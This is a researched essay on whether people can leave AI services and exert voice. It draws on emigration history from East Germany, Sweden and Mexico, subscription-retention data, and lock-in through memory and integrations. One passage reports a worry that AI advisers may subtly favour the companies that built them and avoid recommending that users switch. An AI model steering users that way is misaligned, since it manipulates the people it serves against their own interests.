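*Open-weight models* are the main reason to expect good alternatives. Their developers publish the numbers that make up each model, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify it. The best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by some months, and the price of a given level of ability has been falling fast. A developer cannot take back a model that thousands of firms have downloaded, or raise its price. Stanger reports that a chip announced in May 2026 for ordinary laptops can run a model nearly as capable as the best ones. She adds that the company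 that made an AI agent may still control its permissions, even when the agent runs on a person's own machine.

A delay of some months matters more for some tasks than for others. The shopkeeper needs software that keeps her accounts correctly, and last spring's model may do that as well as this autumn's. The delay matters much more when her AI is competing against another. If her supplier's AI negotiates against hers, or a hacker's AI attacks the one that protects her records, the weaker model may lose, however good it is by last year's standards. The faster AI improves, the further behind the same delay leaves her.

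Restricting a dangerous ability also differs from restricting a whole model. Stanger wants people to prove who they are before they can use AI that could help make a pathogen, and wants less dangerous abilities to stay open to everyone. Such a rule would hardly affect the shopkeeper's choice of software. The computer scientist Boaz Barak is more worried about what restrictions could lead to. In *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog *Windows on Theory*, he warns that closed models face growing restrictions while the United States falls behind on open ones. He fears that power could become concentrated by default, because the strongest systems need ever larger data centres, but he insists that legislators and the public can choose otherwise.

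### The cost of switching

Stanger writes that people who live with these systems have "no exit and no voice". Her evidence about exit is that people cannot take the history they build up with one company's AI to a competitor. Suppose the shopkeeper's AI assistant has spent months learning how she words her orders and which customers pay late. An equally capable rival that knows nothing about her is worth less to her, so the assistant's developer can raise its price by roughly the value of that history before she would leave.

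"No exit" is an exaggeration, since the shopkeeper can use two assistants at once or stop paying for either, and Stanger gives no figure for what people lose by switching. Her example about voice is Facebook's Oversight Board, which the company set up in 2020 to review its decisions about content. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the rules on speech without consulting the board. This supports the claim that a company can ignore an overseer whose powers it defined, which is narrower than the claim that people have "no voice".

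*How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet* (Komaitis, 2026) compares AI with the early internet. Nobody owned the internet's basic protocols, so people who disliked one service could leave it and build another. The most powerful AI systems, by contrast, are closed and expensive, and their use in everyday services makes them hard to avoid. Komaitis puts the probability that AI will on balance help democracy at "effectively zero". But he lists open-source and locally run models as exceptions, and recommends laws that would let users move between systems. If such laws could work, the probability is not zero, because the outcome depends on politics as well as on the technology.

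Economists have made the opposite case. *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, argues that AI agents that search, negotiate and buy for people will greatly reduce the cost of using markets. The shopkeeper's agent could read every rival's contract, translate the foreign ones and convert eight years of accounts. Suppose a rival would save her $1,000 a year, but switching costs $4,000 in fees and lost time. She would need four years to recover the cost, so she stays. If an agent cuts the cost to $200, she recovers it in less than three months.

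This works only if the agent serves her interests and can get at her records. Her supplier might block outside agents, or offer her one of its own that avoids recommending that she leave. Hadshar worries about AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them, whether by design or because nobody noticed a bias in their training. The agent may also be hard to replace, because it now holds the history that used to sit in the shopkeeper's files. AI could let her change accounting software easily but make it hard to leave the assistant that handled the move. Stanger proposes letting people take their history with them, as they can take a phone number to a new carrier.

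### Nowhere to go

A person can leave a country only if there is another one to go to. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that a world government would remove two protections against lasting totalitarian rule: the ability to flee abroad and the ability to compare life under the government with life elsewhere. The families in Lévi-Strauss's account could compare their band with others. Under a single world government, people might blame their poverty on nature because they would have no richer country to look at.

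The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *No escape from World Government* that the ability to escape is the final check on oppression. It gives the example of Cubans who tied empty oil drums to old cars and tried to reach Florida. Supporters of world government might answer that it would be democratic, but the institute finds this naive because existing democracies also spy on their citizens.

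But having many governments does little to protect people who cannot move between them. *Beware Decentralization Without Mobility*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reports a later thought experiment of Caplan's that makes this point with a world of a thousand sovereign countries of equal size. Governments can therefore take away refuge without a world government, by closing their borders or pursuing their critics abroad. A thousand governments would find it harder to stop people from comparing them, since each would have to keep its people from learning about all the others.

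Most of the other arguments do not depend on a single dominant power either. A thousand competing employers could all stop needing nurses, and three rival AI companies could all make it hard for customers to take their history elsewhere. Alternatives get worse if a few leading companies keep their best models back, or if many institutions use the same model. Competition between institutions helps people only if at least one of them gains by treating people better.

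The world is still far from having a single dominant power. Hadshar notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. One speculative route to dominance is for a country or company with a monopoly on the best AI to outgrow everyone else until it owns nearly everything. Its rule might then outlast any earlier dictatorship, because it would have no foreign rivals and AI systems could carry on a leader's policies after the leader's death. Hadshar acknowledges that a single power would remove the danger of war between great powers and the pressure on AI companies to cut corners on safety, but thinks there are other ways to deal with both.

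### Technology as a way out

New technology has often given people ways to leave. The policy analyst Adam Thierer argued this in 2020 in Cato Unbound's *Voice, Exit, and Innovation*, with Uber and Airbnb as his main examples. Economists had argued for decades that taxi and hotel rules protected established companies at their customers' expense, but had changed little. Then the two companies launched without waiting for permission, and within a few years they had enough customers to negotiate with regulators from a stronger position. In Thierer's account, a new way to leave gave force to a complaint that officials had long ignored. He expects AI and other technologies to do the same.

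The legal scholar Ilya Somin agreed that online services had given customers more choice, but replied in *Why Digital Exit Rights Are Not Enough* that they cannot replace the freedom to move. An app lets a passenger avoid the local taxi company, but not the local police. Roughly a third of the world's people live under authoritarian governments, and Somin thinks emigration is probably the only political choice most of them will ever have. Where people live also limits what they can earn, because the same worker produces far more in some places than in others. Cheap translation and remote work might narrow that gap, but they do not give people permission to live in another country.

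Somin also disputes Hirschman's worry that the most demanding people leave and weaken the voice of everyone else. He argues that this can happen only if those people could have forced a reform that the others could not, chose to leave anyway, and had a way out that the others lacked. He thinks this is unlikely, because people who could win a reform would have no need to leave. But complaining is a burden, and in the game with the hospital, a nurse with a good enough offer left even though her complaint would have succeeded. Somin's evidence is stronger than this reasoning. He cites studies in which public schools improved after the government gave parents vouchers to move their children elsewhere. However, those schools had something to lose when pupils left, and AI might remove that condition.

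How soon any of this happens depends on how quickly institutions change. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society, but expect the pace to depend more on people and organisations than on what the models can do. A hospital may have software that could do half its nurses' work years before its managers, insurers and regulators allow its use. Until then the hospital needs its nurses, and their threat to resign still puts pressure on it. Kapoor and colleagues see existing institutions as a source of stability, though they think many need serious reform.

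Slow change gives people time, but it does not determine whether they gain or lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about a gradual loss of influence, so a delay of ten or twenty years would not refute it. Kulveit and colleagues also predict that firms and students will invest less in skills they expect AI to replace, well before it replaces them. A hospital that plans to automate a ward in five years may already see little point in training its nurses or persuading them to stay.

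## Historical evidence: emigration and political change

The history of emigration can be used to test an assumption behind the argument about AI, that being able to leave once gave people some power over their rulers. Researchers have compared places and periods in which leaving became easier or harder, and they disagree about whether the people who stayed gained or lost. This history cannot be used to test whether AI will make people dispensable, because the governments that lost emigrants in the 19th and 20th centuries still needed people to work, pay taxes and fight.

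### How East Germany controlled who left

About 2.7 million people left East Germany for the West between 1949 and 1961, roughly 15% of the population at the start. Many were young and well educated. West Germany was a good outside option because it was richer, shared their language, and gave them citizenship automatically. The East German government made leaving illegal in 1952 and fortified the land border, but people could still cross from East to West Berlin. The government depended on the workers it was losing, and in August 1961 it closed the Berlin route too by building the Wall.

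Even after 1961, the East German government let out about 25,000 people a year, and it chose them carefully. Michel, Miller and Peters (2023), in *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates*, examined a random sample of 540 application files from East Berlin that were open at some point in the 1980s. Officials approved 29% of first applications. They were more likely to approve pensioners and people who had actively opposed the government, and less likely to approve professionals. Some files show that officials turned down medical workers because patients would suffer if they left. Erich Mielke, the head of the secret police (the Stasi), favored letting political prisoners go: "they are eating our food! Why shouldn't they leave?"

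A government that rewards opposition with an exit visa risks encouraging more opposition. East Germany responded by punishing people for applying to leave. Applicants could lose their jobs, come under surveillance or, especially in the early years, go to prison. Known opponents were the most likely to be punished, and only the most determined applicants persisted. Applications also exposed people who had hidden their discontent and whom the Stasi had often failed to find. Michel and colleagues call this strategy a *targeted safety valve*. They report that about two thirds of autocracies have recently used exit visas, no-travel lists or passport controls to decide who may leave.

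Letting discontented people leave eased the pressure on East Germany's government for a while. In 1983 the country was close to bankruptcy, and West Germany lent it two billion marks on conditions that included easier emigration. The Soviet Union, which wanted a disarmament agreement with the West, also pressed for concessions. East Germany began to accept applications from anyone with family abroad. First applications rose from about 10,300 a year to 57,600 in 1984, and over two years about 65,200 more people left than usual.

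Lueders (2025), in *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain*, compared counties that lost many people in 1984 with counties that lost few. The next year, political crimes fell in the high-emigration counties, and illegal border crossing attempts fell by about 15%. From 1987 the pattern reversed. Over the whole period after the reform, illegal crossing attempts in the high-emigration counties rose by more than 200% relative to the others, and petitions about exit visas rose by about half. Lueders suggests this happened because each emigrant gave friends and relatives a contact in the West, and because people had seen that troublemakers got visas.

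The government chose who could leave, so the two groups of counties may have differed in other ways. However, their crossing attempts had followed similar trends before 1984. The rise was also mostly in demands to leave, rather than demands for a better government. The 1984 departures had left some opposition groups too small to act.

### Why Hirschman changed his mind

In May 1989 Hungary began to take down its border fence with Austria, and in September it let East Germans cross. They could already travel to Hungary, so they now had a way around the Wall. Others crowded into the West German embassy in Prague until the two German governments agreed to let them go.

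East Germany had seen no mass protest since 1953. On 25 September 1989, two weeks after Hungary opened its border, people in Leipzig held the first of thirteen consecutive Monday demonstrations. Some protesters chanted "We want out", while others answered "We're staying here" and demanded reform. Lohmann, reviewing research on the protests, puts the largest turnout at more than 300,000, on 6 November. The Wall opened three days later, and East Germany ceased to exist within a year.

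In *Exit, voice and the fate of the German Democratic Republic*, Hirschman (1993) concluded that exit and voice had reinforced each other in East Germany in 1989. His 1970 book had mostly treated exit as weakening voice. East Germany had seemed to fit that earlier view for decades, as West Germany took in East German critics and the opposition at home stayed weak.

The difference was partly in how people left. A Protestant bishop whom Hirschman quotes complained that the emigrants of 1984 had gone "secretly, softly, and silently". In 1989 people left in crowds, and East Germans could watch them on West German television. Unhappy people could see how many others felt the same, and that the government could no longer stop them from leaving. The exodus also alarmed people who wanted to stay, and some of them began to demand changes that would give their neighbours a reason to stay.

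Leaving can itself be a form of protest. In *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989*, Mueller argues that leaving is often the only collective action open to ordinary people under authoritarian rule. The crowd in the Prague embassy was trying to leave, but by refusing to move it also put public pressure on two governments.

In a 2003 study, the sociologists Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim compared emigration and protest across East German districts to test how far the two reinforced each other. The relationship was shaped like an upside-down U, in which more departures went with more protest up to a certain point and with less protest beyond it. Pfaff (2006) explains this pattern in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*. When people leave, those who stay learn that others are unhappy and have something to rally around, but the departures also break up the groups of friends and colleagues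 who would have marched together. If twenty members of a large parish leave, everyone talks about it on Sunday, but if two hundred leave, the people who used to organise the meetings may be among them.

Discontent alone could explain the rising part of the curve, because unhappy districts would have had more emigration and more protest. It less easily explains why protest was lower where the most people left. Michel and colleagues also cite evidence that places with more emigration earlier in the 1980s had smaller protests in 1989. Those places had lost potential protesters without the shock of a sudden exodus.

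East Germany was unusual, however, because few dictatorships border a richer state that will give all their people citizenship. The Soviet Union had also used tanks against protesters in 1953 but chose not to in 1989, and that decision would have made protest safer even if nobody had left through Hungary.

### Swedish emigrants and the people they left behind

Between 1860 and 1920, about 1.3 million people left Sweden, mostly for the United States. This was a quarter of the country's average population over the period. Landowners worried about losing labour, and others about losing conscripts. Politicians repeatedly proposed restrictions, but parliament never adopted them. In 1913 a public commission recommended political reforms to give people more reason to stay.

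Karadja and Prawitz (2019), in *Exit, Voice, and Political Change*, asked whether this emigration changed politics in the places the emigrants left. Comparing places with more and less emigration could mislead. A harsh employer might both drive workers abroad and crush the local union, making it look as if emigration had weakened the union.

Karadja and Prawitz therefore looked for differences in emigration that had nothing to do with local politics. Between 1864 and 1867, severe frosts during the growing season ruined harvests and gave people a reason to leave. Over 95% of emigrants sailed from Gothenburg or Malmö, so leaving was cheaper for people near one of these ports. The researchers used the extra emigration that frost caused in places close to a port. They controlled separately for frost, which might affect politics by making people poor, and for distance to the ports, which might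 affect politics through trade.

This early difference lasted because emigrants wrote home and sent tickets. Up to half of all Swedish emigrants travelled on prepaid tickets. An increase of one standard deviation in the combined measure of frost and closeness to a port raised emigration over the next half-century by 14%. The table gives the main estimates from Karadja and Prawitz's 2018 working paper.

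| Outcome in the municipality | Increase in emigration | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people in a union or the Social Democratic Party, 1900–1920 | Doubling | 2.3 percentage points higher |
| Participation in the 1909 general strike | 10% | 0.32 percentage points higher |
| Turnout in national elections, 1911–1921 | 10% | 0.8 percentage points higher |
| Vote share of left-wing parties, 1911–1921 | 10% | 1.2 percentage points higher |
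| Local welfare spending per person, 1919 | Doubling | 1.1 kronor higher, or about 40% of the average |

These effects are large. The increase in membership would move an average municipality to about the 90th percentile. Welfare spending was also higher in 1918, when rich residents could still cast up to 40 votes each in local elections. This suggests that the rich made concessions before poorer residents could outvote them, although Karadja and Prawitz cannot rule out other explanations.

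They think emigration increased union membership partly because it gave workers a better outside option. Employers could sack, evict and blacklist union members, so joining was less risky for workers who could move to relatives in America. Unions in Stockholm ran English classes and helped members emigrate. American ideas seem a less likely explanation. Temperance lodges and free churches had much stronger American links than unions, but emigration did not increase their membership.

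In the town of Ljusne, emigration gave workers refuge and hurt their employer, but it did not win them a union there. The main employer owned every building in town and banned political and union organising. In 1906, after a clash with the local Social Democrats, it sacked their leaders, and the police threatened others with eviction. More than a hundred workers left for America instead of giving in. The national press covered their departure, which badly damaged the owner's reputation. The plant closed the following year, and the company said it would pay pensions to its older workers.

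The economist Pettersson-Lidbom (2022), in *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, disputes the statistical results. He argues that the study does not properly account for migration within Sweden or for other differences between places, and that frost and distance do not predict emigration well enough to support its method. When he corrects any one of these problems, he finds no relationship between emigration and politics. In 2020 he had also calculated that about 30% of Swedish emigrants were missing from the data.

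In *A response to Pettersson-Lidbom's "Exit, Voice and Political Change"*, Karadja and Prawitz (2020) replied to that earlier version with two tests that showed no bias from the missing emigrants. They also objected that his extra controls removed most of the variation their method relies on. This is a real difficulty because the study covers about 2,400 municipalities but has temperature records from only 32 weather stations. Many municipalities share the same frost record, so the study has far fewer independent observations than municipalities.

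The estimates in the table are therefore uncertain, and the true effects could be much smaller. The evidence that unions used emigration to protect their members does not depend on the disputed statistics. That evidence makes a positive effect plausible but cannot show how large it was.

### Land reform in Mexico

The political scientist Emily Sellars found the opposite pattern in Mexico, where the government began after the revolution to break up large estates and give the land to villages. Villagers generally had to organise and petition to get land, often against landowners who used violence. Many Mexicans were leaving for the United States at the time, until the stock market crash of 1929 and the Depression removed most of the jobs there.

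Sellars (2016) compared areas of Mexico with high and low emigration before and after the 1929 crash. Land reform lagged in the high-emigration areas before 1929, but the pattern reversed after 1930. Village politics did not cause the crash, so this change is better evidence of emigration's effect than a simple comparison between areas would be. However, many emigrants came home in the 1930s, some under pressure from American authorities. They may have increased the demand for land in the same areas, even if the people who had never left behaved as before.

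Sellars's explanation in *Emigration and Collective Action* (2019) is that people find it harder to act together when leaving is easy. Suppose a village of 100 households can win land only if 60 of them join a dangerous petition. If 50 households would rather go north, the 50 with nowhere else to go are too few to succeed, so none of them signs and they get no land.

In later work, which Sellars summarised for a seminar at the University of Oxford, the same pattern appears over a longer period in Mexico, from 1917 to 2000, and in El Salvador from the 1960s to the 1980s. Collective action and land redistribution rose when migration became harder and fell when it became easier. The Mexican government may have understood this. According to Michel and colleagues, in the 1940s it concentrated permits for a temporary work programme in the United States in regions with unrest and many opposition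 members.

### Why the results differ

The Swedish and Mexican results can both be right, because easy exit makes it safer for each person to speak up but also gives them less reason to do so. A Swedish worker who joined a union risked his job and home, but he could emigrate to America if he lost them. A Mexican village needed enough households to commit to a long and dangerous campaign, which was harder when many of them planned to leave.

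Schoppa (2022), in *Taking Voice Seriously*, argues that people have influence when leaving is easy, because rulers fear losing them, and when it is hard, because they have to fight together, but have the least influence in between. This is compatible with Pfaff and Kim's finding that protest was highest at middling levels of emigration, because the two studies examine different things. Schoppa is writing about how hard it is to leave and how much influence people have, while Pfaff and Kim counted departures and protests during a few months of crisis in East Germany. Leaving had suddenly become possible there after being very hard for 28 years, and most people had not yet had time to go.

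It also matters who leaves. Swedish emigrants were younger than the population as a whole but otherwise resembled it, whereas the people who left Germany after the failed revolutions of 1848 included many democrats. *Exit and Voice*, research presented at the University of Lausanne, links their departure to support for the Nazi Party eighty years later. Areas with an emigration rate one standard deviation higher between 1848 and 1854 had a Nazi vote share 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations higher. Earlier and later waves of emigration, which had economic causes, had no significant effect. The researchers point to the loss of local newspapers and changes in social clubs as likely reasons. Other differences between these areas could have affected the vote over eighty years, but the contrast between political and economic emigrants is what Hirschman's story of the demanding parents would predict.

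Emigrants can also influence politics from abroad. Karadja and Prawitz cite several studies in which migration to more democratic countries was followed by more democracy or more political participation at home. By contrast, emigration from Italy during the recession after 2008 held back political change there. Studies of remittances, the money emigrants send home, have found both good and bad effects on political institutions. Remittances probably mattered little in Sweden, where they came to less than 1% of national income.

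Finally, rulers differ in whether they can close the border. Sweden's rulers left it open, and some of them tried to make staying more attractive, though they did not necessarily want people to become independent. In a 1904 parliamentary debate about helping poor farmers buy land, the main dispute was whether the plots should be big enough to live on or small enough that the owners would still have to work for somebody else. East Germany's rulers closed the border. Mexicans lost the option of leaving when jobs in the United States disappeared. Swedish emigration also largely ended in the 1920s, when the United States introduced immigration quotas and then fell into the Depression. People's leverage over their own government therefore depended on a foreign government they could not vote for.

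### What carries over to AI

All these governments and employers depended on the people who left, although not on every one of them. Swedish landowners, for example, needed labourers to harvest their fields. The evidence cannot show what emigration would do to an institution that could replace the labour with AI, but Sweden offers a hint. Karadja and Prawitz found that farmers in high-emigration municipalities switched to more horse-drawn machinery, which needed fewer workers, so emigration gave employers a reason to automate. Swedish workers kept their leverage partly because industry was growing and needed them. If AI could do the new jobs as well as the old ones, mass emigration might raise wages for a few years and then hasten the point at which nobody needed the workers.

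These institutions also had limited reach. An employer in Ljusne could not blacklist a man in Minnesota. East Germany had informants among its emigrants, but watching people abroad took agents and time. Governments can now pursue exiles online. The Stasi also needed the visa procedure to discover its hidden opponents at home. A government that could identify such opponents by having AI read everyone's messages might be able to choose more precisely whom to keep, release or punish. This is an inference from how the East German system worked, and no historical study can test it.

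The lesson about visibility applies more readily to customers and workers, because it concerns what people learn when others leave. Like the emigrants of 1984, a million people who each cancel an AI subscription at home cannot tell how many others are leaving. Only the company has that number unless someone publishes it.

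## Measurements: can people leave AI services and AI decisions?

When a million people cancel an AI subscription, outsiders can now see some of those cancellations in card records, which previously only the company knew about. These records cover people who pay for an AI assistant. Businesses that build products on AI models are also customers, so they can take their money elsewhere, as subscribers can. But people judged by an AI system they never chose, such as job applicants rejected by an employer's screening software, have no money to withdraw, because the employer is the customer.

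### People who pay for an assistant

*Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) studied US card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI between January 2021 and April 2026. The records came from the payments company Fiserv and covered 174 million people. The main analysis uses 82 million of them, because the researchers kept only months in which a person made at least 20 payments (Nordqvist, 2026, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*). This made it more likely that the card was the person's main one.

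In April 2026, only 2.9% of these people paid for any of the four companies' AI services. The share was 2.4% for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic, and nearly all subscribers were on plans that cost $30 a month or less. Depending on the provider, 20% to 45% of customers were still subscribed a year after they started. If people left at a steady rate, a provider would lose about 6% to 12% of its subscribers every month.

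People also switched more often around the release of major new models, which suggests that many of them notice when a rival improves. Egan and colleagues used these choices to estimate how much people care about price, quality and the provider's name. Subscribers were very sensitive to price, and they valued AI in general much more than any one provider. The researchers expect this to keep prices down and leave consumers with much of the benefit, unless one company's models become much better than everyone else's.

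OpenAI also depends on these customers as a group. Consumer subscriptions brought in about 60% of its revenue at the beginning of 2026, compared with about 20% at Anthropic. Those who joined the 2026 boycott of ChatGPT had several similar assistants to choose from. Ordinary subscribers therefore have both things the nurse needed in the game with the hospital, a good alternative and an institution that would be hurt if they left as a group, although losing one person's $20 would hardly affect OpenAI.

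However, a person who stops paying for ChatGPT may still use it. She may have gone back to the free version, or her employer may have started to pay. The card records can't distinguish these cases from leaving, and they don't show why anyone cancelled. OpenAI may not know the reasons either, unless it asks.

Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, found that the whole AI market grew around every major launch they tracked, and that Claude gained users when OpenAI released a new model. Switching can still rise while a company grows. For example, a company with 100 subscribers could lose 10 to a rival's new model while the publicity brings in 15 new ones. But a company that gains more customers than it loses has less reason to worry about the ones who left.

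### Why other figures show more loyal customers

The bank PNC's findings are more favorable to AI companies. Its *Consumer Health Check* (2026) reports that households with an AI subscription had kept it for an average of 7.5 months in a row by January 2026, up from 4.4 months at the start of 2024. The bank described subscriptions as "getting stickier", according to CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*.

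PNC's average excludes households that have cancelled their subscriptions. If a service lost an eighth of its subscribers every month and signed up just enough new ones to replace them, only 20% of any group of subscribers would remain after a year, which is the bottom of Egan and colleagues' range. Yet its current subscribers would have been paying for eight months on average. PNC's 7.5 months is therefore compatible with very low yearly retention.

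The average would probably have risen even if customers had not become more loyal. ChatGPT's first paid plan went on sale in February 2023, so the longest anyone could have held it was less than a year at the start of 2024 and almost three years by January 2026.

Companies that sell market data have published higher retention rates than Egan and colleagues did. The figures in the table come from Earnest Analytics' undated *ChatGPT and Anthropic top paid AI Tools by retention*; PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Plus Has Top Retention Rate Among AI Subscription Services*, a January 2025 report of earlier Earnest data; and YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention*. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also published retention rates in *State of Consumer AI 2025*.

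| Source | Time between the two counts | Share still paying |
|---|---|---|
| Egan and colleagues | One year | 20% to 45%, depending on provider |
| a16z | One year, most recent customers | ChatGPT 68%, Gemini 57% |
| Earnest Analytics | Nine months | ChatGPT 74%, most other AI tools 20% to 40% |
| PYMNTS | Six months | ChatGPT Plus 71%, Claude Pro 62% |
| YipitData | Six months, from December 2025 | ChatGPT 80.4%, or 72.5% for people who also paid for Claude |

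Some of the gap comes from how each company counts. YipitData started with everyone who was subscribed to ChatGPT on 31 December 2025. That group included many long-standing customers who had already stayed past the early months, when people trying out a service tend to cancel. YipitData also warns that it may miss some cancellations. Earnest describes a "retention smile", in which the share of ChatGPT customers still paying eventually rises. That can happen only if Earnest counts people who cancelled and came back as retained.

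These differences may not explain the whole gap between 45% and 68%, so the true rate for ChatGPT is uncertain. But even by the highest yearly figure, almost a third of paying customers leave within a year.

Staying is also weak evidence of satisfaction. Some people keep paying because they forget to cancel or never get round to it, although PNC's economists took long subscriptions as a sign that people find "ongoing value" in them. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, tested for this inertia at ten subscription services by looking at what happened when a customer's payment card was replaced, for example because it had expired. The subscription then ended unless the customer renewed it, and many more people cancelled in those months than in others. Their estimates imply that inertia roughly doubles what sellers earn from the same initial subscribers. The study isn't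 about AI, but nothing suggests that people remember to cancel chatbot subscriptions more promptly than other ones.

### Using several assistants at once

Using several competing services at once, or *multihoming*, makes it easier to leave any one of them because people already know how the others work. Egan and colleagues found that multihoming was common among paying customers but became less common as the services improved. One likely reason is that a customer who once paid for one assistant to write and another to program can now use either for both, so she has fewer subscriptions even though her alternatives are better.

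Card records also miss people who pay for one assistant and use another for free. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users, both paying and non-paying, in June 2026. Four in five had tried a second assistant, and about 43% named different main assistants for at least two kinds of task. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58%, Gemini for 25%, and Claude for 7%, though Claude had a third of the programming tasks.

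Paying for two AI services appears to be much rarer. Of about 43,300 people in YipitData's panel who paid for ChatGPT at the end of 2025, fewer than 6% also paid for Claude. Those who paid for both were somewhat more likely to drop ChatGPT over the next six months. Having Claude may have made it easier to leave, or they may have been more demanding customers to begin with.

Zou's survey also suggests a limit to what leaving can achieve, since customers can't punish a practice they don't know about. More than 80% of users said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but about 60% did not know whether their own assistant's developer trained its models on them. When choosing between hypothetical plans, people were willing to pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, more than half the price of a typical subscription. They would presumably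 leave a provider over this if they knew a rival treated them better.

People may also underrate alternatives they have never tried. Among people who had heard of Claude but did not use it, 41% ranked it among the three assistants they trusted most, compared with 76% of its users. Zou, of the firm Profound, notes that one survey can't show whether using an assistant makes people trust it or people choose the one they already trust.

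### Businesses that build on AI models

The company that makes the shopkeeper's stock and accounting software may rent an AI model. Its program sends text to the model over the internet, and the company pays for the amount of text sent and received. If the model's developer raises the price, the software company can leave, even if the shopkeeper can't easily leave the software company.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied this market with data from Microsoft's cloud service Azure and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives programmers access to hundreds of models through a single connection. They found that popular models did not stay popular for long. In December 2025 the ten leading models on OpenRouter had about 60% of usage, and none had existed that February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point in the year.

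Teams have continued to switch models quickly. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports that in data from the web-hosting company Vercel, models have a half-life of six weeks and most traffic goes to models less than two months old.

Customers can switch models without switching developers, though. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell by nearly as much as use of the new one rose, and rival models lost very little. Those customers had upgraded while staying with Anthropic. The changes in which developer led the market are better evidence of competition, but they might partly reflect new customers arriving rather than old ones leaving, because total usage was growing fast.

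Open-weight models give businesses another way to leave an AI provider. Demirer and colleagues found that these models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores. Several providers often offer the same open model, so a business can switch providers without changing models. By December 2025, 14 open models were each available from at least ten providers, while most closed models were available from only one. A provider that charged 10% more than others for the same open model had about 11% less usage, partly because OpenRouter's software automatically chose cheaper providers.

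Yet most businesses did not choose the cheaper open models. Open models rose from about 25% of usage on OpenRouter in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December as new closed models became popular. Test scores may not measure things that businesses care about, such as reliability or customer support. The existence of open models can still limit what closed developers charge.

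Most businesses in the Azure data relied mainly on one model. The share that used more than one in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025, but most of these firms gave over 90% of their usage to a single model, so they were probably just trying out the others. Azure also offered mainly OpenAI's models at the time, and a firm that used two of OpenAI's models still depended on OpenAI.

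OpenRouter's customers are unusual too. Many are young software companies, and they chose a marketplace whose main attraction is easy switching. A hospital whose patient records, security checks and staff training all depend on one supplier would find it much harder to move. By comparison, the typical supplier of ordinary business software kept 91% of its revenue from existing customers in 2025 (Lisa, 2026, *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*).

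Firms that rent storage and computing power from cloud providers rarely switch, even though they, like AI customers, have large, well-known alternatives. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. It blamed technical differences between the clouds and the fees that providers charge customers to move their data out. The cloud and AI figures measure different things, so their ratio doesn't show how much more likely AI customers are to leave.

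The same few companies sell much of the world's access to AI models. A hospital that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud might switch to another model in the same catalogue, and Amazon would still keep the hospital's records and receive its monthly payment. AI developers can therefore compete hard for customers while the cloud company that sells their models faces little risk of losing those customers.

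### How lock-in builds up

Subscribers can leave easily now partly because many of them have little to lose. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for recipes can easily switch to another. *Lock-in*, when switching gradually becomes too difficult or expensive to be worth it, tends to come later, as people give an assistant more of their work.

Over the first few months, the shopkeeper's assistant builds up notes that a rival assistant would lack. Developers call these notes its *memory*.

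She then connects the assistant to her email, her bank and her stock list. These *integrations* let it act for her, for example by ordering more candles when she runs short. To replace it, she would have to connect everything again, check what the new assistant may do with her bank account, and watch it for a while before she trusted it. A company has an advantage if it also owns the services she connects. Lisa reports that in 2026 Google began connecting its Gemini assistant to people's Gmail, photos, YouTube and search history. A rival may be able to read her Gmail with her permission, but only Google decides how well that works.

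Long tasks create a less visible obstacle to leaving. OpenAI and Anthropic both return parts of a model's reasoning to business customers in encrypted form. The customer's program stores this *encrypted session state* and sends it back with the next request so that the model can continue where it stopped. Another developer's model cannot read it. This hardly matters for a question that takes ten seconds, but if an agent has spent four days reorganising the shopkeeper's accounts, a rival that took over could read the finished pages and not the reasoning behind them. Encryption also has legitimate uses, such as stopping competitors from copying a model by training on its reasoning.

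Inertia is a further barrier to leaving. The shopkeeper may know that another assistant is better and cheaper and still put off the move until after Christmas. In Zou's survey, people rated habit among their reasons for staying with their main assistant. Claude's users gave it the lowest score of any group, but that was still 3.3 out of 5.

These costs add up, so together they can keep a customer from leaving even when no single one would. Suppose switching to a rival would save the shopkeeper $200 over the next year. Rebuilding the memory would cost her $80 worth of time, the integrations $100 and the unfinished work $60. The total is $240, so she stays. A tool that transferred her memory for free would cut the total to $160, and she would leave.

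### Taking the history along

Some tools help people move their data between AI assistants. ChatGPT users can download their past conversations. Anthropic offers new users a prompt to paste into their old assistant, which then lists what it remembers about them, and they can paste that list into Claude. Developers have a good reason to build import tools like this, because they help win customers from competitors, but less reason to make it easy for their own customers to leave.

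This kind of import depends on the old assistant's list, which may leave things out. The newcomer can't easily check it, since she has probably forgotten much of what she told the assistant. The list also doesn't transfer her integrations or unfinished tasks. In the example, the import was enough to make switching worthwhile, but it wouldn't have been if she had connected ten services instead of three. After the move, the new assistant starts building its own memory of her.

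European law goes further, because the General Data Protection Regulation already entitles people to receive the personal data they have provided to a company in a format that other companies' software can read. This covers what the shopkeeper typed, but not necessarily what the assistant worked out from it, such as a guess about which customers will pay late, which may be what she would miss most.

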